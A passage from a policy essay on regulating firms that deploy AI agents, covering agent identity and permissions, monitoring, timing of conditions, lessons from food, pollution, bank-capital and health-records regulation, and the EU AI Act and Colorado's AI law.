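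In a typical design, the agent asks a server for a token, a digital pass that lets its holder do certain things for a limited time. The server checks the insurer's policy and issues the token or declines. The payment system checks the token before it pays. Firms can already use published standards for most of this. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, OAuth 2.0 governs how servers issue tokens, and SCIM lets a firm create and cancel accounts across many systems. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer addition to OAuth, allows narrower permissions. With it, the insurer could issue a token for one payment of up to £200 on one claim, whereas an older token might have covered payments in general.

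A regulator could write conditions in these terms, such as a maximum payment, a list of forbidden actions or a token that expires within the hour. The conditions would apply whichever vendor's product the insurer had bought, so the common standards partly make up for having several vendors. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes binding each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking both every time the agent does something critical. If the insurer replaced the model, the old signature would no longer match, and a regulator could require fresh tests before the insurer approved the new model.

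All of this assumes that the agent has its own identity. When an employee lends an agent a login, the payment system records the agent's actions under the employee's name. Many firms also give agents a permanent key, which works for anyone who obtains it. Agents that run on an employee's own computer may never enter a central register. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a vendor's study of its own customers in which security teams could see only about a third of the AI in use. The vendor sells detection tools, so it has reason to find a large hidden share, but even if that share were much smaller, the "High" rating for excludability would cover only the agents a firm knows about.

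Organisations are also still building the systems needed to identify and control agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, told NIST in March that people expect more detailed control over agents than identity systems yet provide. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the official Doug Cossa said in August that the American government had no unified way of establishing agents' identities across its agencies. A regulator that required every insurer to register its agents would be asking for something the government has not yet done itself.

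NIST's work shows that a standard can take a long time even when most of its parts exist. Booth and colleagues asked for comments on their concept paper between February and April 2026. NIST (2026) finished its guidance on protecting tokens in September, and its staff published design principles for agent identity in October. In November, Galluzzo (2026) counted more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but described the demonstration project as still planned. The project will begin with agents inside a firm's own systems and later cover agents that arrive from outside, such as a customer's shopping agent, which a firm can hardly identify.

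Permissions limit what an agent can reach but don't ensure that it decides well. An agent with a £200 limit can still pay £180 to the wrong person or refuse a claim it should have paid. Wrongful refusals are particularly hard to control with a payment limit, because an agent can refuse a claim without using the payment system. The limit therefore protects the insurer's money much better than it protects the customer, and a regulator worried about unfair refusals would need a separate permission for closing a claim.

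### Evaluation and monitoring

Someone has to check the agent's decisions against the correct ones, and it is usually the deployer, who also chooses the cases, defines an error and writes the report. Suppose that 95% of an insurer's claims are simple and the agent gets them all right, but it gets 40% of the difficult ones wrong. The insurer can truthfully report 98% accuracy, which hides the high error rate on difficult claims.

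A rule can reduce this freedom by fixing the measure in advance. The NHS programme asked every network for the same kinds of figures from before and after the AI was introduced, which made it harder to report only the flattering ones. A regulator could also ask for the underlying records and recalculate some of the figures, but the records may be incomplete. Booth and colleagues asked the industry how agents could log their actions so that outsiders can verify the logs and nobody can secretly alter them, but did not offer an answer.

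*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) distinguishes between having policies, dashboards, reviews and audit evidence, which can support governance, and being able to understand, act on and correct the system that staff use. A firm may have the first without the second, and this applies to training as well as here. A useful condition would therefore require the firm to respond to problems as well as report them. For example, the insurer might have to suspend the agent's permission to refuse claims whenever a monthly sample of its refusals contained more than a set share of mistakes. The agent's permissions would then help enforce the monitoring, as access controls would help enforce training.

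### When to set a condition

A regulator who knows which investment to use as a control point still has to decide when to act. David Collingridge described why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so closely tied to everything around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

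Complementary investment accounts for much of the cost of the change. An insurer's engineers can add a log of every decision while they are still designing the claims process. If they add it two years later, they have to reopen a working connection, retest it and retrain staff who are used to the old screens. According to Rothschild and colleagues, firms that automate pieces of an old process for a long time similarly build up "organizational debt" around the old arrangement, and a later rebuild costs them more.

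A simple calculation shows when acting early is worth it. Suppose that a condition costs *e* to meet now and *l* to add in a year's time, and that waiting would allow harm worth *h* in the meantime if the condition turns out to be necessary. If *p* is the probability that it does, acting now costs *e* for certain, while waiting costs *p* × (*l* + *h*) on average. Acting now is cheaper when

*p* > *e* ÷ (*l* + *h*)

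Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator is considering two conditions for the insurer, and that lacking either one when it is needed would cause £150,000 of harm. Giving each agent its own identity and a full log costs £20,000 during construction and £150,000 afterwards. Waiting therefore risks £300,000 in later work and harm, so the regulator should require it now if the chance of needing it exceeds 20 ÷ 300, or about 7%. Having a person review every refused claim costs £100,000 a year in wages, and starting a year later does not raise that cost. The regulator should impose this condition immediately only if the chance of needing it exceeds 100 ÷ 150, or about 67%.

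The two conditions differ because one is hard to add later. A regulator who knows little can therefore begin with the things that are hard to retrofit, such as separate identities, logs, a way to switch the agent off, and figures on how the work went before AI. The figures are the hardest to add later, because a hospital may be unable to reconstruct them once the tool is in use. Payment limits and approval rules can start as rough guesses, since an administrator can change them in an afternoon. This approach is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The logs also give the regulator the evidence it lacked at the start.

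Firms do not all invest at once, which makes the problem easier. Large American businesses are well ahead of small ones in using AI, and few of any size have rebuilt their workflows around it. A regulator can impose light conditions on the first few insurers, watch what happens, and write firmer conditions for later ones. The risk is that suppliers' engineers bring the early designs to later firms before the regulator has learned anything. Nine months after NIST's concept paper, a conference session still described the project as planned. An AWS team working in 45-day cycles could have completed six cycles in that time.

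### Shared suppliers as an alternative

If a few suppliers build for everyone, a regulator might do better to start with them, because no agency could inspect the claims process, hiring process and accounts of every large American firm. Three companies sell most cloud infrastructure, and only a few developers supply the leading models. These suppliers can cut off a customer, which a training provider cannot do. Their engineers can also make a safeguard the default setting, so that one change reaches thousands of firms, including small ones that would not have read the rule.

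Governments have already tried to use cloud companies in this way, but for a different purpose. According to Sastry and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) included a requirement to identify foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Applying such a rule requires knowing who the customers are and how much computing they use, and a cloud company knows both. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, far more than any insurer would need to run a claims agent.

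The main reply is that suppliers do not see how a firm uses what they sell. Two insurers could rent the same model from the same cloud provider and connect it to similar records, but one might use it to suggest decisions that a claims handler checks, while the other might let it refuse claims with no appeal. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* argues more generally for governing the system in use, because the same software can mean different things in different workplaces.

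The reply is stronger against cloud providers than against developers. A company that hosts a model receives the request and produces the answer, and with an agent it may also produce the instruction to refuse a claim. It could notice that a customer is using its model for insurance, but it would not know whether anybody at the insurer reviewed the refusal, whether the claimant complained, or whether the claim was genuine. If the insurer ran a downloadable model on its own computers, no cloud provider would see even the request and the answer.

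The objection therefore holds only for some conditions. A supplier is well placed to ensure that every agent has its own identity, its tokens expire and its logs are switched on, because these are features of the product. Whether a person checks the refusals depends on the insurer, and only the insurer can answer for it. In the NHS programme, a regulator that relied on the suppliers alone could have checked that the tools worked as advertised, but not that a radiologist had looked at the scan first.

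## What happened when governments set such conditions before AI

Before AI, regulators had to supervise firms whose inner workings they could hardly see. In several industries, governments set conditions on how firms planned their work, tested their models or used their data systems. Researchers have since measured the effects of some of these conditions, and a regulator of claims agents can learn from their findings.

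### Making firms plan for their own risks

Most regulation either tells a firm which equipment or method to use or limits the harm it may cause. Management-based regulation instead makes the firm plan its own controls. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain that such rules typically require a firm to identify hazards, decide how to reduce them, train its staff, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. The regulator may check the plan or whether the firm follows it.

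American food regulators took this approach in the 1990s, partly because inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at carcasses and smelling them. A meat processor has to chart every stage of production and find the "critical control points" where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It checks on a schedule that the limit is being met, records the results and investigates any breach.

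Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to do best when the regulator cannot cheaply measure the harm, and when firms differ so much or change so fast that no single method suits them all. If the harm is easy to measure, a limit on it usually works better, because each firm can find the cheapest way to comply. If firms are similar, the regulator can work out a good method once and require it everywhere.

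AI looks like a strong candidate for management-based rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI has too many uses, designs and possible harms, and changes too quickly, for fixed rules to keep up. They prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore while somebody holds the other end. They accept that a narrow use, such as AI-assisted braking in a car, can still face an ordinary performance test. By the same reasoning, a regulator could test a chest-scan tool on scans with known diagnoses, and keep management-based rules for AI agents whose work differs from one insurer to the next.

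One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how a leash can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The human operator, whose job was to take over in such cases, was allegedly watching television on a phone.

A firm may also prefer not to know about its risks. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that decides in two steps, first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. What the regulator has to enforce depends on which of these steps the firm would take without being required to.

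| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts' law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with planning open to inspection | A firm that finds a pollution cut would cost more than it saves |
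| No | No | Both | Food safety |

Enforcing only the plans that firms choose to make can discourage them from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover an improvement that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million. The firm then expects to lose $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), so it does better not to plan.

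An insurer would have a similar choice under the earlier proposal to suspend a claims agent's power to refuse claims after too many mistakes. The fewer refusals the insurer checked, the less likely it would be to find enough mistakes to require suspension. The regulator would have to set the sample size and preferably select some of the sample itself.

Inspectors also need to be able to judge a plan. In the early years of the food safety programme, the Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year and usually examined one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors still had plans that broke the rule.

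The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. A meat plant's process may change little in that time, but an insurer can change its AI agent's instructions in an afternoon. A regulator with a similar backlog would be reviewing plans for agents that had since changed.

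### Pollution plans in fourteen American states

The planning law in Massachusetts, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, began as an alternative to a ban. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to Woburn, where many residents blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the late 1980s, campaigners looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals, and industry negotiated the 1989 act instead. Firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals had to study how they used them and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner had to certify.

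Firms did not have to follow their plans, and the public could not see the plans. The state expected some firms to find savings they had never looked for. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans.

Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared how toxic releases changed over time at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without a planning law. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants above a certain size report their releases each year. Releases fell close to 30% further at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to have changed their processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years.

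Speir, in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a 2007 review of a book on such strategies, describes an earlier comparison in which releases seemed to fall much faster in states with planning laws. But those states already had lower releases before the laws took effect. Bennear compared changes, which matters because a difference that was there from the start does not explain why one group later improved more. However, a state that passes a planning law may also be pressing its factories in other ways, and plant statistics can only partly account for that.

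Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of programme, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. Some of the reduction was probably real, because the kinds of projects firms were planning do reduce releases. *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) estimates that a single project cut releases of the targeted chemical by an average of 9 to 16% in the first year. Changing raw materials made a large difference, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. If firms did the cheapest useful projects first and then ran out, the effect of a planning law would fade in the way Bennear found.

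The threat of a ban gave Massachusetts its leverage. The planning law itself did not slow factories, which kept running while managers wrote their plans. An insurance regulator could require a similar plan for an AI claims agent at little cost. The plan would probably help with mistakes that cost the insurer money, such as paying the same claim twice. It would help much less with wrongful refusals, because Massachusetts relied on firms to act in their own interest, and an insurer that finds wrongful refusals has to pay more claims.

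Even for pollution, Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. A study of 14 pulp mills, reviewed by Speir, supports this conclusion. Mills run by the most committed managers released a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. But over time, the industry's largest improvements came when governments tightened the legal limits.

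### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Older rules set this amount by broad categories of loan. Basel II, which an international committee of supervisors agreed in 2004 and European countries applied from 2007, let a bank calculate the amount from its own models of how likely each borrower was to default, if its supervisor gave permission. Banks badly wanted this permission because capital is expensive, and a bank whose models showed low risk could save a lot of money.

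To get approval, a bank had to go through several steps.

1. It collected at least five years of data to support its estimates of default.
2. It used its ratings in real decisions, such as whom to lend to, for at least three years. Supervisors would not accept a system that a bank had built only to qualify.
3. It had people who did not stand to gain from a loan assign or approve the ratings, and it regularly compared its estimates with actual defaults.
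4. The supervisor examined the system and approved or refused it. German banks then moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time.
5. For the first three years, a floor kept the bank's total capital from falling below 95%, then 90%, then 80% of what the old rules would have required.

These conditions are stricter than any in the planning laws. They also include a safeguard, because a bank that relies on a model to decide whom to lend to should want the model to be accurate.

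*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a 2016 working paper, Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual ones.

Understating the chance of default by one percentage point can cut the capital a bank must hold against a loan by a fifth. For every €100 lent to a large company, the Basel formula requires about €9.20 of capital if the chance of default is 2% a year, and about €7.40 if it is 1%. These figures assume that the loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45% of it in a default.

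Defaults rose in the recession that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis, which could explain why even models built in good faith predicted too few of them. The recession would not easily explain why the errors were larger where banks gained more from them. A 2014 draft of *The limits of model-based regulation* adds that loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and carried higher interest rates, although the models rated them as safer. The banks apparently knew that these loans were riskier and charged more for them. If so, they were using one estimate of risk to lend and reporting another, which the requirement to use the reported estimates in their own lending should have prevented.

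Comparing estimates with outcomes did not stop this either. It is hard to prove an estimate wrong. Suppose a bank has 200 similar loans and says 1% of them will default in a year. Four default, twice as many as predicted. If the bank's estimate were right, four or more defaults would still happen by chance in about one year in seven, so the supervisor cannot prove the estimate was too low. Defaults also cluster in bad years, so the bank can blame the year instead of its estimate.

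A claims agent would be easier to check than a model that predicts loan defaults. It might decide thousands of claims a month, and an auditor could have experts redo a random sample within weeks instead of waiting years for borrowers to default. The data requirement would have to change for AI, because an insurer can't have five years of data on a model that its supplier replaces within a year. A regulator could instead require the insurer to test each new model on years of old claims with known outcomes before using it. Staff would have to keep some of these claims from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to pass.

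Behn and colleagues also found that large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones. Building a model, collecting the data and passing an inspection cost about the same for any bank, but large banks could spread the cost over more loans. Conditions on AI agents may well put small insurers at a similar disadvantage. The delay did less damage, because a bank waiting for approval could still lend under the old rules and use its model to choose borrowers. The supervisor held back only the capital saving. An insurer could similarly let an agent recommend decisions while staff kept making them until the regulator was satisfied.

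Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude in a research brief, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their evidence suggests that an insurer's own estimate of its agent's error rate should not determine how much the agent may do unsupervised. A £200 payment limit is crude, but the insurer cannot loosen it by producing a lower estimate.

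### Paying hospitals to use electronic records

Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the American government ran a $27 billion programme to encourage hospitals and other providers to adopt electronic health records, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2017). To qualify, a hospital had to buy a system that met a federal certification standard and use it in specified ways, known as "meaningful use". At first, for example, it had to record the smoking status of more than half of its patients aged 13 or over. From 2015, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, paid less to hospitals that did not meet the requirements.

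Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible for the hospital payments, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs*, so other hospitals could serve as a comparison group. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used eight years of survey data to compare how fast the two groups adopted electronic records systems. The yearly gains below come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

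| Hospitals | Yearly gain before payments | Yearly gain after payments began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 points |

Adoption sped up by 3.2 percentage points a year even at hospitals that were not eligible for the payments. Subtracting that from the 11-point increase at eligible hospitals leaves about 7.8 points a year as the effect of the programme.

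The two groups differed, since the ineligible hospitals included psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals and had barely begun to adopt. The eligible hospitals were further along, at a stage when adoption tends to speed up without help. The logistic method used earlier for electric motors gives a rough check. Federal survey figures show that 9.4% of acute care hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008, and 15.6% in 2010. At that growth rate, 44% would have had one in 2015, but 84% did. On this evidence, the payments cut the time hospitals needed to reach that level by roughly half or more.

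It is less clear whether hospitals used the systems well. Many doctors complained that meaningful use had them ticking boxes, and some of the requirements support that complaint. At first, hospitals could meet the requirement on exchanging records with other providers by carrying out a single test. A later rule required more than 5% of patients to view their records online, or to download or send them. Hospitals could not make patients do this, and in 2015 the government cut the requirement to one patient. In 2016, after most hospitals had installed their systems, Congress had to pass a separate law to stop hospitals and software companies from blocking the exchange of records.

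Software companies also had reasons to game the programme. The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks, a large supplier, passed a certification test by writing the 16 drug codes used in the test directly into its software, which should have been able to look up any drug. The company paid $155 million in 2017 to settle this and other allegations. Companies are likely to game AI certification in a similar way if it uses a fixed set of questions.

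In remarks reprinted in Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein conceded that the programme might not feel like money well spent, given the many problems with the systems, but expected that it would in ten years. The government got the systems into hospitals quickly but had much less control over how staff used them.

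Governments have this kind of leverage only where firms want public money. It worked especially well on for-profit hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Insurers and banks are already buying AI with their own money, so a government would have to pay them a great deal to accept conditions they disliked. Governments have more leverage over public hospitals. For example, the NHS withheld money from its fund for chest-scan tools until trusts supplied baseline data.

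### What slower adoption cost

Conditions on data can also slow the adoption of a useful technology. Before HITECH, only some American states had laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing patients' information. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker used the differences between states to estimate that these laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24%. If 50 hospitals in a state would have had electronic records without such a law, about 38 had them with it.

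Miller and Tucker's explanation is that records systems are worth more when hospitals can exchange records, so a law that restricts the exchange makes every hospital's system less useful. States where people care more about privacy might have adopted the systems more slowly anyway. To allow for these differences in attitudes, Miller and Tucker also used sign-ups to the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketing calls. The results were similar.

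In *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?* (2011), Miller and Tucker then estimated what hospitals lost by not having the systems. They followed American counties for 12 years and found that a 10% increase in births at hospitals with electronic records was associated with 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 live births, or roughly one newborn death in thirty at the time. The reduction came from conditions that need careful monitoring, where quick access to records should help. Estimates based on the privacy laws also showed a strong fall in deaths. They put the cost of the systems at about $531,000 for each baby saved, which is low by the standards of American health spending.

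Together, the two studies imply that some newborns died because of privacy laws. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the laws affected newborn deaths only through records systems, and that hospitals that bought the systems were otherwise similar to those that did not. Neither study estimates the value of the privacy that patients kept. Part of the laws' effect was to delay adoption rather than prevent it, since most hospitals had a records system by 2015 regardless of state law.

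Other patients may have lost much less by waiting. In *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care*, Leila Agha (2014) studied 2.5 million Medicare hospital admissions between 1998 and 2005. Hospitals that adopted the technology billed about 1.3% more, with little effect on deaths, readmissions or harmful drug reactions. The same kind of system may have saved lives in newborn care, so a rule that slowed adoption everywhere would have done far more harm to newborns than to older patients.

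The result for privacy laws may only partly apply to AI. A hospital can use a chest-scan tool without exchanging data with other hospitals, so a restriction on sharing between hospitals should slow the tool's adoption less than it slowed the adoption of electronic records. But if the tool runs on a supplier's computers, a restriction on sending scans to outsiders could prevent hospitals from using it.

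## AI laws that reach into the deploying organization

Governments have begun to write such conditions for AI itself, and several of their rules cover training, data, monitoring and human oversight. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026, after lawmakers had postponed some and weakened others.

| Rule | Who must do what | Applies from | Who checks | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
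| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Suppliers and users of AI support their staff's AI literacy | February 2025, weaker since July 2026 | National authorities | Mostly left to national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Users of high-risk AI provide trained oversight, suitable data, logs and notice to workers | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | National authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
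| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private firms assess the effect on people's rights | December 2027 | National authorities receive the results | Mostly left to national law |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Firms explain automated decisions and offer some people a human review | January 2027 | State attorney general | Action by the attorney general |
| US rules for federal agencies | Agencies test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | April 2026 | Mostly the agencies themselves | The agency must stop using the system |
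| US bank guidance | Mainly large banks validate and monitor models, excluding generative AI and agents | April 2026 | Bank examiners | Nothing |
| French labour law | Employers with 50 or more staff consult the works council on new technology | In force | Works councils and courts | A court can suspend the system |
| German labour law | Employers agree with the works council on technology that can monitor staff | In force | Works councils and courts | A court can stop its use |

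### What the EU asks of firms that use AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through the "digital omnibus", officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or pricing life and health insurance, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, as many medical devices do.

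Under the EU AI Act, a Paris hospital that bought a chest-scan tool like the NHS's would probably be using a high-risk system. An insurer using an agent to settle claims probably would not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing some policies but not paying claims. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but until it adds claims settlement, the Act's main duties for deployers probably won't apply to such an agent, even though it could wrongly refuse thousands of people's claims.

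For high-risk systems, the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page matches most of the investments that deployers make. A deployer must

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and if it appears to pose a risk, suspend it and tell the supplier and the authority
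- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not list access permissions among deployers' duties, although they offer the strongest control over an agent. A supplier could still limit permissions through the instructions that come with its system, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions for a hiring tool allow it to rank applicants but not reject them, an employer that lets it send rejections breaks the law.

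Other duties are looser. Banks and insurers can meet the basic monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. Deployers have to keep logs for only six months, so a job applicant who learns after eight months that software filtered out her application may find that the employer has deleted the record.

Public bodies must also check that a high-risk system appears in an EU register, and they may not use it if it doesn't. An official can confirm the registration without a visit, but needs an inspection to judge whether a supervisor has enough training and authority. The compliance firm Standard Intelligence puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small firms the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms.

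### An assessment that nobody has to approve

Article 27 comes closer to a control point, because it applies before a deployer first uses a system. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, lenders that score borrowers with AI, and life and health insurers that use AI for pricing. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, each deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how often and for how long, and who could be harmed and how. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and how the deployer will respond if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

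The deployer then sends the results to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. The authority does not have to approve them, and Article 27 sets no waiting period. The Act's list of fines covers deployers' breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, which leaves most penalties for breaching Article 27 to national law.

The paperwork could still help inspectors, because Article 27 makes some deployers describe how they have arranged the work and who is responsible, which outsiders otherwise struggle to see. Inspectors can then compare the description with what staff do. This only works if authorities have enough people to read the assessments and visit some of the firms, as American food inspectors found when they had to review meat plants' safety plans.

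The omnibus made the assessment easier to write by letting a deployer refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. But a data protection assessment mainly covers the use of personal data. An insurer could handle a customer's data lawfully and still overcharge them because its model was wrong.

A deployer that builds a lot around a general tool may also take on a supplier's duties. If a bank turns a general-purpose chatbot into a system that scores borrowers, the Act treats the bank as the system's provider, the party responsible for its design, testing and documentation. The omnibus requires the original supplier to give the bank technical documents and access, and to explain known limitations. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers have an obvious reason to put this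 in their terms, which could leave the bank with the duties but without the documents it needs to meet them.

### A training duty that shrank before enforcement began

The literacy duty in Article 4 covers far more firms, because it applies to any AI system, not only high-risk ones. From 2 February 2025, suppliers and deployers had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough to use it sensibly. On 27 July 2026, the European Union replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

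National authorities were due to begin supervising the AI literacy duty on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The stronger version had therefore applied for almost eighteen months without supervision, and the weaker one replaced it a week before supervision was due to start. A draft by the Council of the EU (2026) would have removed the duty from firms altogether and had governments and the Commission encourage them to train their staff.

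The sanction for breaching the AI literacy obligation was weak from the start. Cabral (2025) points out that the Act's main provisions on fines do not mention literacy, and calls it strange to create an obligation without a corresponding fine. A country could still introduce one, because governments must set penalties for any breach of the Act. The omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office fine firms it directly supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them. These firms are mainly developers that build products on their own models, along with very large online platforms. An insurer that rents a model remains under national supervision.

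Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on firms, especially small ones. The change probably weakened protection only slightly, because an authority with only training records as evidence would have struggled to show that a firm had failed to "ensure" literacy. Article 26, which does not yet apply, is more specific and requires that the person who oversees a high-risk system have authority as well as training.

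### Why the EU postponed the deployer duties

Articles 26 and 27 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The omnibus took effect six days earlier and moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union says it delayed the rules because neither the technical standards that tell suppliers how to comply nor the national authorities that would enforce the rules were ready on time. Without standards, each supplier would have had to guess what counted as accurate or secure enough, and might have paid for testing that it later had to repeat. Without authorities, careful firms would have paid to comply while careless ones ignored the rules.

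These reasons for postponement are stronger for suppliers than for deployers. An employer does not need a European standard to choose who supervises a hiring tool or to tell workers about it. Other deployer duties do depend on the supplier, which must build the logging and write the instructions the deployer follows. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for naming supervisors and informing workers, and postponed the rest.

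Critics of the delay can also point to how quickly suppliers now install AI agents. An AWS team could complete ten of its 45-day cycles in the sixteen months between the old date and the new one. Firms that build their systems in that period will do so before the duties that might have shaped the design apply.

Many of those systems may stay exempt after December 2027. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market or in use by the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus clarified that the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If a supplier sells a hiring system to one employer in 2026, another employer could buy the same system in 2029 and still be exempt, provided the design had not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

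The exemption gives private firms a reason to finish before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if a newer version would make fewer mistakes. It may not last long for products whose suppliers replace the underlying model every few months, though it is unclear whether a new model inside an otherwise unchanged product would count as a significant change. Firms that build during the delay can also leave out logs and separate agent identities, safeguards that are expensive to add later.

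### Colorado's law, replaced before it took effect

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in May 2024. As Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains, it would have required organisations deploying high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of each system and take care to prevent discrimination. The risk-management requirement was much like the management-based rules for food and pollution. The start date moved from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect.

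Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It applies to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether to hire them. Firms must tell people before using such a tool. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the technology's role, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that firms must keep records for three years, six times the EU's minimum for logs.

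People can also correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy campaign group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people a firm has treated unlawfully cannot sue under it.

Colorado's AI law now regulates individual decisions instead of how firms prepare to use AI. An employer can deploy a screening tool without assessing it first, which removes the control point before deployment. But it will have trouble explaining a rejection within 30 days unless it has recorded what the tool did, and it cannot offer a human review unless someone has the time and authority to do one. These duties could lead firms to invest in logs and oversight, although the law prescribes neither. They are also harder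 to meet with a standard document, because each request concerns a specific decision. Their weakness is that a firm hears only from people who notice that something went wrong and ask about it.

According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the retreat followed worries about overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's law and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not just an executive order, but the threat may have helped to change Colorado's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new version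 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

### Federal agencies and banks

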